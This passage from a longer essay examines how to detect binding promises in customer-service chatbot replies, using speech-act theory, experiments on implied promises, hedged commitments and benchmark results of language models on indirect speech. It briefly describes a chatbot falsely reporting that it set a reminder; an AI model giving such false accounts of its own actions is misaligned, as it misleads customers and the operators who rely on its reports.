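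Reading the whole conversation would solve part of the problem. It would reveal Bakke's instructions and the price that Quinn called reasonable. It would also show whether the customer accepted an offer, rejected it or asked for something else, and whether the chatbot had identified itself as software.

Other facts that matter to a court are not in the conversation. The transcript of the BMW exchange does not include the car's market value, which bears on whether Giacomelli should have noticed the mistake. It also does not show whether Ontario law requires a signature or what the dealership had told customers about who could approve a purchase. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) recommends that no AI system make a binding purchase offer without defined controls and human approval. That is sensible, but a limit that exists only in the dealership's internal rules may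 not help it against a customer who could not have known about it.

Legal enforceability is therefore a poor target for a detector that works from text. A better target is whether a reasonable customer who had followed the whole conversation would take the reply as a promise by the operator to do something. People can judge this from a transcript, and it is close to the first question courts ask. It also fits the moral sense of "binding", if the chatbot speaks for its operator. For the operational sense, the detector should also extract who must act, for whom, what they must do and on what condition. A lawyer can then review the replies where enforceability matters, using the price lists, terms and local rules that the detector didn't have.

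## Recognising openly worded commitments

A reasonable customer will most easily recognise a promise when the chatbot uses the word "promise". "I promise to refund you on Friday" is an explicit performative, a sentence whose speaker performs an act by using a verb that names it. Few verbs can be used this way. Searle (2010), in *How Performatives Work*, observes that people can promise a visit by saying "I promise to come and see you", but nobody can fry an egg by saying "I fry an egg". A detector can't simply search for "promise", because people also use the word in sentences that promise nothing, and they make most of their promises without it.

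### The "hereby" test

Explicit performatives usually have four features. The subject is "I" or "we", the verb is in the simple present, the verb names the act, and "hereby" fits in front of it. "I hereby promise to refund you on Friday" sounds stiff but makes sense. Hardly anyone writes "hereby" in a chat, so the test is whether a reader could insert it without changing what the sentence does. Austin found the word useful because it shows that the utterance itself performs the act. "Passengers are warned to cross the track by the bridge only" could be a warning or a description of what usually happens at the station, but with "hereby" it can only be a warning.

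Changing the person or tense of a promise normally turns it into a report. "I promised to refund you" reports an earlier promise, and "he promises to call" reports someone else's. In one of Austin's examples, a parent says "he promises, don't you Willy?", but Willy hasn't promised until he says so himself.

But performatives can lack any of these marks. *Performatives* counts "You're fired" as explicit, though its subject is "you". *Hereby explained* (Eckardt 2012) adds "King Karl promises you a cow", which can be a promise if the king or his herald says it. A company's chatbot does much the same when it writes the company's name instead of "we". Searle points to "I'll come to see you next week, and that's a promise", which names the act with a noun, in a separate clause.

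A sentence can also have these marks without being a promise. "I promise you it's raining" has the right subject, tense and verb, but nobody can undertake to make it rain. Kissine (2008) notes in *From predictions to promises* that "I promise" can simply mean "I tell the truth". A chatbot that writes "I promise you the parcel left on Monday" is likewise committing itself to the truth of a statement. "Hereby" is little help because, as Austin noticed, people can also say "I hereby state". The words after the verb are a better guide. If they don't describe something the speaker will do, the sentence isn't a promise in the sense that matters here.

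"I promise him things every week" also fails as a promise, in this case because it describes a habit. Searle's "I promise too many things to too many people" and a chatbot's "We promise delivery dates only for items in stock" describe habits too. The "hereby" test works well on these sentences because adding the word changes their meaning. "I hereby promise him things every week" is odd, but it no longer describes a habit.

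Eckardt concludes that no simple linguistic signal or combination of signals identifies performative utterances. "I hereby bore you" may be true, but the speaker bores the hearer through the effect of the words, not by declaring it. In another of her examples, someone laughing helplessly begs a friend to stop joking, and the friend answers "I hereby promise to never be funny again". The answer has all the signals of a performative, but both of them know it isn't a promise. The "hereby" test therefore works best for a person who already understands the conversation and is unsure whether a sentence performs an act or reports one.

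### Why saying "I promise" is enough

Austin thought that "I promise" shows how to take the words that come with it and does not describe anything, much as raising one's hat shows that a bow is a greeting and not an attempt to look at the flowers. Conversation seems to support him, since it is strange to answer "I invite you to come to my party tonight" with "No, that's not true".

Many later philosophers have held that such sentences are statements, and that making the statement is what makes it true. They can also explain the strange answer. According to Mark Jary, whose argument Eckardt recounts, the hearer has just witnessed the invitation and so is in no position to deny it. *How performatives work* (Bach and Harnish, 1992) compares performatives to standard indirect speech acts, in which a speaker performs one act by way of another. The speaker states that they are promising, and the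 hearer works out that this utterance must be the promise, since nothing else could be. In a refined version of this view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the practice is so common that hearers jump straight to the conclusion. The encyclopedia also reports Marga Reimer's objection that hearers don't seem to take these sentences as assertions.

Searle's 1989 essay rejects the statement view. Condoravdi and Lauer (2011) set out his argument in *Performative Verbs and Performative Acts*. For Searle, a theory must explain how a performative utterance performs the act it names, guarantees its own truth, and does both through its literal meaning. He holds that promising requires an intention. Stating an intention commits the speaker to having it, but the speaker may still lack it, so the statement can't guarantee the promise. He argues instead that performatives are declarations,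 like adjourning a meeting. Saying "I promise" manifests the speaker's intention to promise, which he thinks is enough to make the promise. The utterance is also a true statement, but only as a consequence of making the promise.

Condoravdi and Lauer accept Searle's three requirements but drop the intention. When Peter says "I promise to get the tickets", they take him to be stating that he is now communicating in a way that commits him to act as though getting the tickets comes first. Stating something commits a speaker to act as though they believe it. Peter must therefore act as though he believes he has this commitment, and he can't do that without acting as though getting the tickets comes first. So he has the commitment he described, which makes his statement true.

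Eckardt tries to reconcile the two camps by arguing that a performative must refer to itself and that the speaker must also define it as the act in question. She compares this defining to a painter deciding whether a painted frog is male or female when male and female frogs look alike. Her account explains the joking promise, which refers to itself but which the joker never defines as a promise.

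All these theories agree that a serious "I promise to refund you on Friday" is a promise, but their differences affect how to build a detector. Austin's original contrast suggests a choice between the labels "statement" and "promise", whereas the statement view suggests that one sentence can carry both. Allowing both is safer, because a reply can misinform a customer and bind the shop at the same time. Bach and Harnish hold that hearers have to work out that a promise was made. If so, a detector needs the conversation they worked it out from, at least where the wording isn't standard. Searle's and Eckardt's theories are harder to apply to chatbots, since a transcript doesn't show what a model intends, if it intends anything.

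Condoravdi and Lauer's account suits the task best because it relies only on public facts. They find that a report such as "Peter promised to get the tickets" can be true even if Peter never used the word "promise". In the right context, he could have said "I will get the tickets" or "You will have the tickets tomorrow". This suggests that a person labelling chatbot replies can check for a commitment by asking whether the customer could truthfully tell a friend, "The shop promised to refund me on Friday".

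### From "I will" to a promise

Kissine thinks many commissives, perhaps most, contain no performative verb. No language is undisputedly known to have a grammatical mood for promises like the imperative for commands, though Korean may have one. Kissine asks why "I'll proof-read your paper for tomorrow" still counts as a promise unless something indicates otherwise.

When "I'll attend the meeting" is a promise, the promise has to come from something other than the verb. Kissine tests whether "will" can mean something like "am obliged to" by putting "it's possible that" in front. "It's possible that you must present the paper alone" is still about an obligation. "It's possible that I'll attend the meeting" isn't, though it should be if "will" could mean "must".

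His own explanation begins with prediction. "This tree will blossom next week" works as a prediction if the speaker and hearer share the assumption that it might. A prediction about one's own deliberate action also expresses an intention. People form intentions against a set of beliefs that make success certain, so a hearer who thinks the speaker sincere and well informed will give the action a probability of 1. This is why "I promise to possibly attend the meeting" sounds wrong.

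A hearer may make plans based on a speaker's prediction, and changing them takes effort if the predicted action never happens. People avoid those who repeatedly mislead them about the future, so speakers benefit from making their predictions come true. A speaker can do this with "I'll proof-read your paper", though not with "this tree will blossom". The prediction therefore gives the speaker a reason to do the proofreading even if they no longer feel like it, and Kissine takes this reason to be the commitment.

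A statement such as "I'll write those letters tomorrow" is a promise only by default. The speaker can cancel the promise by adding "I can't promise, though", which would make no sense after "I promise". There is also no promise if both parties know that the hearer doesn't care, as when the hearer replies "What makes you think I care whether you write them or not?" A criminal who has just received a five-year sentence can't promise to spend five years in jail either, since that will happen regardless.

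Kissine finds some support in research on children. Six- and seven-year-olds condemn a person who doesn't turn up at the swimming pool just as much when that person had only mentioned going as when they had agreed to meet someone there. A detector that flags every "I'll" makes the same mistake of treating a stated plan as a promise. The evidence fits his claim that understanding a promise takes more than understanding a prediction, but it doesn't test the more speculative, evolutionary part of his argument.

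One of Kissine's exceptions is that no commitment arises if both parties know that the hearer doesn't believe the speaker, for example because the speaker is notoriously unreliable. This exception is unsuitable for chatbots, because a shop could escape its promises by using a chatbot that nobody trusts. A customer who replies "I'll believe it when I see it" has not given up a promised refund. Kissine also applies his account to threats, so a detector based on it has to check separately whether the customer would want the action.

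### Predictions, intentions and narration

Austin imagines asking someone who has said "I shall be there" whether that is a promise. The words allow three answers: yes, it is a promise; no, the speaker only intends to be there; or no, the speaker can only foresee it, knowing their own weaknesses. Speakers can make clear which they mean, for instance by adding "probably" to a forecast or "without fail" to a promise, but often they don't.

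The best way to separate predictions from promises is to check whether the speaker controls the outcome. When a shop tells a customer "Your bank will show the refund by Friday", that is a prediction, because the shop doesn't run the bank. "You'll have your refund by Friday" is harder to classify. If the shop issues refunds itself, a customer will reasonably read the sentence as a promise, even though it contains neither "I" nor "we". If the customer has just asked how long banks take, the same sentence may be an estimate.

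Stating an intention isn't in itself a promise, though Searle allows that "I intend to come" may be an indirect one. Kissine explains that it usually isn't, because anyone who sincerely promises to do something also intends to do it. A speaker who mentions only the intention has chosen to say less than they could, so the hearer infers that they are reluctant to promise. That seems right for customer service, where a customer who asks "Will you refund me?" and is told "We intend to" has good reason to feel uneasy.

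Chatbots also narrate what they are doing, as in "I'll now explain how refunds work". This sentence is in the first person, concerns a future act within the chatbot's control and offers something the customer wants, so it looks like a promise by every measure so far. But the explanation follows at once, leaving the customer nothing to wait for after the reply ends. Austin puts similar phrases, such as "I turn next to" and "I quote", among cases of suiting the action to the word. If the explanation is missing, the reply is incomplete, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the shop broke its word.

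A good test is whether anything remains to be done after the reply ends. "I'll check your order now" is narration if the result appears in the next line. If the reply stops there, the customer is still waiting for the result, and a detector should flag the sentence as a commitment. The label depends on what comes after the sentence, so a detector that reads one sentence at a time can't assign it reliably.

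### Approvals, guarantees and finished actions

A reply can bind the shop without referring to the future. "Your refund is approved" is a declaration only if the chatbot has the power to approve refunds. If it does, "Your refund is hereby approved" would mean the same. Austin notices a similar ambiguity in "it is yours", which can mean "I give it you" or "it already belongs to you".

The customer usually can't see whether the chatbot has the power to make a declaration, so it makes sense to label the reply a declaration and check the chatbot's powers separately. The reply deserves a flag because, as Austin observes, giving a verdict commits people to what follows from it, such as awarding damages. A detector that looks only for future actions will miss this kind of commitment.

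A guarantee can promise an action or vouch for a fact. "We guarantee to replace this part if it fails" is a conditional promise, while "This part is guaranteed new" is a claim about the part's condition. Austin lists "guarantee" among the commissives, but he also remarks that guaranteeing that something is the case works more like a statement. A factual guarantee still matters to the shop because sales law can treat it as a warranty and give the buyer a remedy if the part turns out to be used, so it needs a label separate from ordinary statements. It also matters who gives the guarantee, since "The manufacturer guarantees this part for two years" reports another company's commitment.

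"Done, reminder set" is a report, although it is so short that it looks like a performative. Austin points out that a person can accept a bet by saying "Done", but saying that a reminder is set does not set it. Two of the tests he proposes for doubtful cases support this reading. One is whether the act could take place without the words, and a program can set a reminder silently. The other is whether the words could be literally false rather than just insincere, and these would be false if no reminder existed. If the chatbot took no action, the reply is a false action claim, which someone can confirm immediately from the system's records. "I'll remind you at nine", by contrast, is a promise, and nobody can tell until nine whether the chatbot will keep it.

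The meaning of "Done" on its own depends on the request. It reports an action in reply to "Set a reminder for nine", but from a shop's model in reply to "Will you hold the coat for me until Friday?", it is closer to an acceptance, and the shop has agreed to hold the coat.

### Words that commit someone else, or nobody

Austin called the language of plays, poems and jokes "parasitic" on ordinary use and left it out of his theory. He notes that Walt Whitman does not seriously incite the eagle of liberty to soar. He adds that the meaning and force of "Go and catch a falling star" may be perfectly clear even when we can't tell whether the speaker is joking or writing poetry. The best evidence that a promise is fictional is therefore the request that produced it.

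If a user asks a chatbot to play a shop clerk so that they can practise complaining, the "clerk" can promise a refund without binding anyone. Once the user stops role-playing and asks about a real order, a promise can be binding. It can also be binding when the operator chose the persona. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" was a made-up name, but the dealership used it for real business with a customer who wasn't role-playing.

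When a chatbot drafts a letter, it may be unclear who "I" refers to. Austin notes that a signature ties written words to a person, as uttering them does in speech. Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord, and the chatbot writes "I'll pay the rent on Friday". The "I" is the user, who promises nothing until they send the letter, and the chatbot's operator never promises anything. The case is harder when a customer asks a shop's own chatbot for a letter from the shop confirming a refund. The customer asked for those words, but the shop's system produced them in the shop's name, so a person should review the reply.

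Quoting a promise normally doesn't commit the speaker either. "The courier's website says 'we will deliver by noon'" reports the courier's words. But when a shop's chatbot quotes the shop's own terms, "we will refund you within 14 days", it repeats a commitment made by the party it speaks for. A rule that ignores all quoted text would miss that commitment.

The following replies come from an imaginary shop's chatbot. Unless the table gives other context, a customer has asked an ordinary question.

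| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise we'll refund you on Friday." | Promise | The verb names the act, and the shop will do what follows. |
| "I promise you the parcel left on Monday." | Commitment to truth | "Promise" vouches for a past event. |
| "We promise delivery dates only for items in stock." | Statement | It describes the shop's usual practice. |
| "We'll hold the coat for you until Friday." | Promise | The shop controls the action and the customer wants it. No "promise" is needed. |
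| "Your bank will show the refund by Friday." | Prediction | The bank controls when the money appears. |
| "We're planning to restock this coat in May." | Statement of intention | The shop describes its plans and undertakes nothing to this customer. |
| "I'll now explain how refunds work." (The explanation follows.) | Narration | Nothing remains to be done when the reply ends. |
| "Your refund is approved." | Declaration | A customer would take it as the shop's decision. Someone should check whether the chatbot can approve refunds. |
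| "This part is guaranteed new." | Guarantee of a fact | It promises no action, but the shop may owe a remedy if the part is used. |
| "Done, reminder set." | Report of an action | It is true or false already, and the system's records will show which. |
| "I'll pay the rent on Friday." (The user asked for a letter to a landlord.) | No commitment by the shop | "I" is the user, who has not sent the letter. |

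## Recognising promises that are implied

A chatbot can make a promise in a sentence that names no action and contains neither "I" nor "we". Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can you hold this price until Friday?" and it answers, "That won't be a problem." A reasonable customer would expect to pay the same price on Friday, even though the reply is literally only a prediction that there will be no difficulty. Making a promise by way of a statement is called an indirect speech act.

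### From the literal statement to the promise

Searle's 1975 paper *Indirect Speech Acts* explains how a hearer can work out what a speaker is indirectly doing. In his main example, one student suggests going to the cinema and another replies "I have to study for an exam". Searle reconstructs in ten steps how the first student can tell that this is a refusal. The same kind of reasoning leads from "That won't be a problem" to a promise:

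1. The customer has asked about holding the price until Friday. This was itself an indirect request, because people often ask for something by asking whether the hearer can do it. "That" in the reply must refer to holding the price.
2. The customer assumes that the chatbot is cooperating and that its reply is relevant.
3. A relevant reply to a request accepts it, refuses it, suggests an alternative or asks for more details.
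4. Literally, the reply does none of these. It predicts that holding the price will cause no difficulty.
5. The reply therefore probably means more than it literally states.
6. The customer knows some relevant facts. Shops set their own prices, and when they refuse to hold one it is usually because doing so would be inconvenient.
7. A speaker can properly promise only what they are able to do, which Searle's 1975 paper counts among the preparatory conditions for promising. The reply indicates that the shop is able to hold the price and has no reason to refuse.
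8. The reply therefore probably accepts the request, and to accept a request for a future action is to promise that action.

The conclusion is only probable. Searle notes that his student could have added "but let's go to the movies anyhow", in which case the remark about the exam would not have been a refusal. The chatbot could likewise add "but I'll have to ask the manager", which would cancel the implied promise without contradicting anything it had said.

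### Rival accounts and what they need as input

David Gordon and George Lakoff, in *Conversational Postulates* (1971), proposed rules that link literal acts to indirect ones. A speaker can make a request by stating a sincerity condition about themselves ("I want you to hold this price") or by questioning one about the hearer ("Can you hold this price?"). They use "sincerity condition" more broadly than Searle does, to include ability. A matching rule for promises would let a speaker promise something by stating that they can do it. The rules apply only when context shows that the speaker means more than the literal statement or question. Searle thought such rules were unnecessary because hearers can reach the same interpretations through ordinary reasoning and the conditions for each speech act.

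Jerry Morgan argued in 1978 that hearers often understand an implied meaning without reasoning it out. He distinguished conventions that fix what words mean from conventions about how people use them. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but people use it as a request so regularly that nobody has to work this out. "Are you able to pass the salt?" means much the same but sounds more like a real question. Similarly, "No problem" is better established as a way of accepting a request than "That won't be a problem".

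In *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980), James Allen and Raymond Perrault built a computer model of a clerk at a railway station. When a passenger asks what time a train leaves, the model infers that the passenger plans to board it and gives the platform as well as the time. To do this, it represents actions with their preconditions and effects. Someone who asks whether an action's precondition is met may well want the action done. In the shop, the customer plans to buy on Friday at today's price, which works only if the shop holds the price. By replying that this is no problem, the chatbot tells the customer that the plan will work.

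| Account | How the hearer recognises the promise | What a detector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Reasons from relevance and the conditions for promising | The customer's message and background facts about the shop |
| Gordon and Lakoff | Applies a rule that links a stated condition to a promise | The conditions, what "that" refers to, and evidence that more than the literal meaning is intended |
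| Morgan | Recognises a conventional way of accepting | A stock of such phrases and the occasions for using them |
| Allen and Perrault | Infers the plan behind the words | The actions open to the shop, with their preconditions, and what each side wants and believes |

A classifier that sees only "That won't be a problem" has almost none of the context it needs to recognise a promise. It can learn from its training data that people often use the phrase to accept requests, but it can't tell whether anyone has made a request. If the customer had asked "Will my old charger damage this phone?", the reply would be a statement about chargers. If the customer had written "I've lost my receipt", it might be a promise to accept a return without one. In the BMW Toronto case, the force of "sounds reasonable" likewise depended on the price the customer had just named. Even human annotators have trouble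 interpreting "okay" on its own.

Giving the detector the customer's last message helps a great deal, but that message may also be indirect. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that requests had become more indirect, implicit and fragmentary, with fewer politeness markers. A detector may therefore have to recognise "price til friday?" as a request before it can recognise the reply as a promise.

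### Do people hold speakers to what they meant?

These accounts explain how a customer could infer a promise, but not whether people blame a speaker who breaks an implied one. *Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three online experiments with North American adults. In each experiment, participants received one of two stories in which a speaker failed to do something. They then rated from 0 to 5 how much they agreed that the speaker owed an apology, that they would rely on the speaker in future, and that the speaker had failed to live up to a promise.

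Each story had three versions. In one, the speaker made an explicit promise and the hearer relied on it. In another, the hearer relied on something that the speaker had left at least partly implicit. In the third, the promise was explicit but its exact terms didn't matter to the hearer.

The first experiment, with 255 participants, left only part of the promise implicit. In one story, Jack needs his €200 back by Monday to pay his rent, and Ben replies, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back." Ben pays on Thursday, so he does what he literally said but not what Jack needed. In the explicit version, Ben adds "before Monday". In the version without reliance, Jack's rent isn't due until Friday.

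Participants were about as unwilling to rely on the speaker in future whether the deadline was implicit or explicit, but they were more forgiving when the deadline hadn't mattered. Differences between versions explained about 19 per cent of the variation in their answers (η² = 0.19). Ratings of whether the speaker had broken a promise followed a similar pattern (η² = 0.16), though the difference between explicit and implicit wording narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

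The second experiment, with 294 participants, compared explicit promises with ones that were entirely implicit. In the implicit case, Andrea asks Jen to check her thesis, which is due in three days, and Jen answers "I have some free time tomorrow" but returns it a day after the deadline. Reliance again clearly affected participants' willingness to trust the speaker (η² = 0.29), while explicit wording had no detectable effect. But participants were somewhat more likely to judge that the speaker had broken a promise when it was explicit (p = 0.046).

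The third experiment used a video and a comic strip with 310 participants, and its results were less clear. In the video, someone says "You can leave it here" about a laptop and then fails to watch it. Trust and judgements of a broken promise did not differ significantly between the three versions. Bonalumi and colleagues suggest that their version without reliance failed because the other people at the table had never agreed to watch the laptop either. In the comic strip, which was about fetching umbrellas, reliance again affected trust (η² = 0.38), but explicit wording showed no effect. However, participants thought an apology was more necessary after an explicit promise than after an implied one. They were also more likely to say the speaker had broken a promise when it was explicit but unimportant than when it was implied and the hearer relied on it.

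Bonalumi and colleagues conclude that people hold speakers to what they meant, not just what they said. The results on trust support this, since explicit wording made no significant difference to trust in any of the six stories. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that wording has no effect on trust, and wording did affect whether people said a promise had been broken. The experiments also had no version in which the promise was implied and nobody relied on it, so they can't show whether reliance matters as much for implied promises as for explicit ones.

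An earlier study by Diana Mazzarella and colleagues, *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (2018), found the opposite: people were more willing to keep trusting a speaker who had implied something false than one who had asserted it. Both findings can be right, because Mazzarella's experiments concerned commitment to truth. A hearer who draws a false conclusion from a hint may feel partly responsible for it. That excuse is weaker for Jen, who knew about the deadline when she answered.

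The law also sometimes distinguishes what people say from what they imply. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a man asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account replied that his company had once had one. His answer was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself. The US Supreme Court held that this wasn't perjury. Contract law is less literal because it uses an objective test, so a shop can't assume that an implied promise is legally safer than an explicit one.

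The most useful finding for a detector is that reliance can determine what a promise covers, although it doesn't prove that a reply was a promise. If a customer explains that they are paid on Friday and need the price held until then, the reply "Sure, we'll hold it" means until Friday. A detector should extract that deadline even though it appears only in the customer's message.

The experiments also suggest changing the question that labellers answer. Asking whether the customer could truthfully say "The shop promised" works well for explicit commitments, but people seem to tie the word "promise" partly to explicit wording. For implied commitments, it may be better to ask whether the shop would owe the customer an apology if it did nothing.

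### How well language models recognise indirect speech

Most recent tests of language models on implied meaning leave promises out or don't score them separately. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) covers only indirect directives, which it pairs with pictures. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) covers indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance or action, and expressions of feeling.

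The clearest exception is a Korean test by Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*. Its 240 multiple-choice items come in pairs in which the same sentence has a different force in each context. In one item, a girl asks what is for dinner tomorrow and her mother says that it is beef. This is information. In the paired item, the girl says that she wants beef and her mother gives the same answer, which is now a promise. The table gives the percentage of indirect items that people and some of the models answered correctly:

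| | Requests | Promises | Expressions of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (52 people) | 72.5 | 76.9 | 90.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63.3 | 73.3 | 87.5 |
| Mistral Large | 37.5 | 54.2 | 75.0 |
| Solar 10.7B | 32.5 | 38.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 20.8 | 45.0 |

Llama 3 8B did no better on promises than guessing among the four options, which would score 25 per cent. Claude 3 Opus came close to the human score. Both people and models did best on expressions of feeling, most of which used common Korean idioms. Morgan's view would predict this, since readers can recognise an idiom without working out its meaning from the context.

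The human scores are low enough to raise doubts about some of the test's correct answers. In one item, restaurant staff tell a queue of customers "It's sold out", and the answer marked correct is that they are suggesting the customers go elsewhere. All 52 participants and all 12 models chose "providing information". Since the participants were all native speakers, the marked answer is probably wrong. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

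Newer models do much better on a similar task. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models in English and Chinese. Their indirect-speech category covers requests and intentions that a speaker doesn't state outright, but it has no separate score for promises. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97 per cent in English and 100 per cent in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93 and 98.

Another part of the test is closer to the price-hold example. Models have to classify an indirect reply to a question as yes or no, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Gemini scored 86 per cent in English and DeepSeek 66. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered these scores.

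More than 84 per cent of the models' errors on indirect speech came from taking it literally. A detector with this tendency would miss the promise in "That won't be a problem" and find promises where there are none. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors in Indian languages. The Malayalam farewell "poyittu varam" literally means "I will go and come back", and the models took it as a promise to return immediately. They also took a Hindi speaker's "Let's see, I'll try", a polite refusal, to mean that she planned to come.

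Singh and colleagues also show that the format of a test strongly affects scores. Their speech-act category includes requests, offers, refusals and warnings. When Gemma-4-31B could choose from four interpretations, it scored between 89 and 100 per cent on this category in the four languages tested. When it had to decide whether a given conclusion followed from the text, contradicted it or did neither, it scored between 45 and 67 per cent. Each score is based on only about ten items, but the gap appears for every model and language when the categories are combined. Deciding whether a reply contains a promise is more like the harder task, because the detector has no list of plausible interpretations to choose from.

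*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) includes commissives (promises, offers and guarantees), but only those made by asking questions. In one item, someone asks a younger sibling who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People read this as an offer of help, but the model's answer was that the speaker was mocking the sibling's weakness. Human annotators agreed less often with the intended meaning of commissives and directives than with that of insults or rhetorical remarks. Arai and Ren don't break down the models' scores by these categories.

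On Arai and Ren's 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67 per cent and people averaged 88 per cent. The gap probably overstates people's advantage. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, and they chose the hard ones partly because models had disagreed with the annotators. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent.

A reply can also imply a promise and later cancel it. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such changes. They first asked whether a model accepted an implied meaning, then added a remark that weakened or cancelled it. On short invented dialogues, GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 81 per cent of the implied meanings, compared with 91 per cent for people. On excerpts from real telephone conversations, it recognised 44 per cent, compared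 with 78 per cent for people. It lowered its confidence after the cancelling remark in only 36 per cent of the telephone excerpts, compared with 92 per cent for people.

The last comparison is probably unfair to GPT-5.4. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated its confidence from ten sampled answers per item. If all ten already rejected the implied meaning, its confidence could not fall further, and the item counted as a failure. Some of the implied meanings are also debatable. In one excerpt, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which supposedly implies that the speaker plays golf there. Two linguists checked whether the implied meanings in a sample of the dataset were plausible, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.34. Their raw agreement was 85 per cent, but this was because they judged most items plausible.

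None of these tests measures how often a model would detect an implied promise in a shop's chat logs. An operator can start to find out by writing pairs of conversations like those in the Korean test, where "That won't be a problem" answers a request in one and a factual question in the other. If a detector gives both replies the same label, it isn't using the customer's message properly.

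## Reading hedged and conditional promises

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot to hold a price until Friday. The reply "I'll try" is a hedge, wording that weakens what a speaker says or how firmly they say it. The reply "If you pay a deposit, we'll hold it" is a conditional commitment, because the shop has to act only if the customer pays. A detector will report promises the shop never made if it ignores such wording, and will miss binding promises if it assumes that every hedge or "if" rules out a commitment.

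### What a hedge weakens

A hedge can apply to the act of promising ("I think I can promise you a refund"), to the speaker's ability ("I should be able to refund you"), to the effort they undertake ("I'll try to refund you") or to the content of the promise ("I'll refund you around Tuesday"). Each kind of hedge leaves the shop owing something different.

"I can promise you a refund on Friday" is normally a plain promise, although it literally means only that the speaker is able to make one. Adding "I think" makes it seem uncertain whether the chatbot may promise the refund, so a customer who told a friend "The shop promised to refund me" would be exaggerating. The shop doesn't owe the refund yet, but it owes the customer a definite answer because the reply suggests that one is coming. A member of staff should therefore see the reply before Friday.

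A speaker can also express doubt after making a promise. "I promise to mow your lawn, but I don't know whether I will" sounds absurd. In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor explains this with a rule that people should promise only what they know they will do. By that rule, a chatbot that can't tell whether a refund will go through is right to hedge. But someone who breaks the rule has presumably still promised. If a chatbot writes "I promise we'll refund you on Friday, but I don't know whether we will", it is safer to label the message a commitment, since the customer shouldn't lose the refund because the chatbot contradicted itself.

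Whether a statement about ability is a commitment depends on what the customer asked. *Empty Commitments* treats "I can help you set reminders" as a statement of capability, not a commitment, which is right when the chatbot is describing its features. But if a customer has just asked for a refund, they would reasonably take "I should be able to refund you by Friday" to mean that the shop will pay if it can, because the shop would look dishonest if it wrote on Friday that it could have paid but decided not to. The hedge allows for a real obstacle, and the shop should tell the customer if one comes up.

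"We'll refund about $40 around Tuesday" is a firm promise with approximate terms. The shop has to pay close to $40, and paying on Wednesday would probably be acceptable, but paying the following month wouldn't. A detector should record the terms as approximate, because changing "around Tuesday" to a Tuesday deadline would make the promise stricter. "We'll refund up to $50" sets a maximum but no minimum, so it commits the shop to less than it seems to. If terms are too vague to apply, a court may refuse to enforce them.

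### What "I'll try" commits a speaker to

Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to try is worth having. Berislav Marušić imagines someone whose partner is leaving to fight in a war and who wonders whether to promise to wait. People often break such promises, so promising to try might seem more honest. Marušić objects that it is unclear what trying would involve. If it means resisting temptation, the promise is as likely to be broken as a promise to wait. If it doesn't, the promise gives the partner too little.

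D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) reply in *Promising to Try* that promising to try is often the responsible thing to do. If a friend with an unreliable car promises only to try to meet you at the station, the friend is warning you to have another plan. An Olympic luger whose daughter begs her to promise a gold medal can promise only to try, because the result also depends on her rivals, but nobody would doubt her commitment. A shop whose chatbot writes "I'll try to get the courier to come back today" is in much the same position as the luger. It doesn't control the courier, so it hasn't promised a second delivery, but it does have to contact the courier.

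Two cases from the philosopher Pruss (2020) help show how much a promise to try requires. In the first, a man has promised to try to email a paper tonight. His first attempt fails, but the problem is then fixed and a prompt appears with the option to send the message. Clicking "No" because he has already tried would be outrageous. In the second, he has promised to try to phone someone and then calls them by accident. He didn't try, but it would be silly to insist that he call again on purpose. The promise is really about the result. Similarly, if a shop promises to try to issue a refund and runs into a payment error, it has to try again once the error clears, but if the refund goes out automatically, it doesn't have to do anything more.

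Some speakers use "try" to avoid committing themselves. In another of D'Cruz and Kalef's examples, a car salesman takes a small deposit on Friday and promises only to try to hold the car until Monday. Not selling a car takes little effort, they point out, so by saying "try" he falsely suggests an obstacle outside his control. They conclude that he is dishonest and has made no promise. The charge of dishonesty seems right, but a buyer who has paid a deposit would reasonably expect him not to sell the car to someone else before Monday. If a detector is designed to judge words as a reasonable customer would, it should count his as a commitment. The same applies to a shop that says it will "try" to hold a coat, because holding it is entirely up to the shop.

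"I'll try" can also be a polite refusal, as it was for the Hindi speaker in Singh and colleagues' test, though a refusal is a more plausible reading in reply to a party invitation than to a request for a refund. Even when the words are sincere, D'Cruz and Kalef admit that it is hard to know whether someone has tried their utmost, but a shop's records can at least show whether anyone tried.

### Graded strength

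Some hedges sound weaker than others, but a score on a single scale wouldn't show why. Amrhein (1992), in *The comprehension of quasi-performative verbs in verbal commitments*, explained the strength of four verbs by two things they convey about speakers: whether they want to do something and whether they are sure they can. "Promise" conveys both, "hope" conveys only the desire, "agree" conveys only the certainty, and "guess", as in "I guess I'll do it", conveys neither.

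Amrhein tested this model in two experiments in which people read the verbs in short dialogues. In the first, they answered yes-or-no questions about the speaker's desire or ability. They responded faster when the verb conveyed the desire or ability than when it conveyed a lack of it. In the second, the dialogue also stated what the speaker wanted and could do. People read the commitment faster when the verb matched these statements, as when a willing and able speaker used "promise". They also judged how committed the speaker was. The results of both experiments suggested that readers process desire and ability independently.

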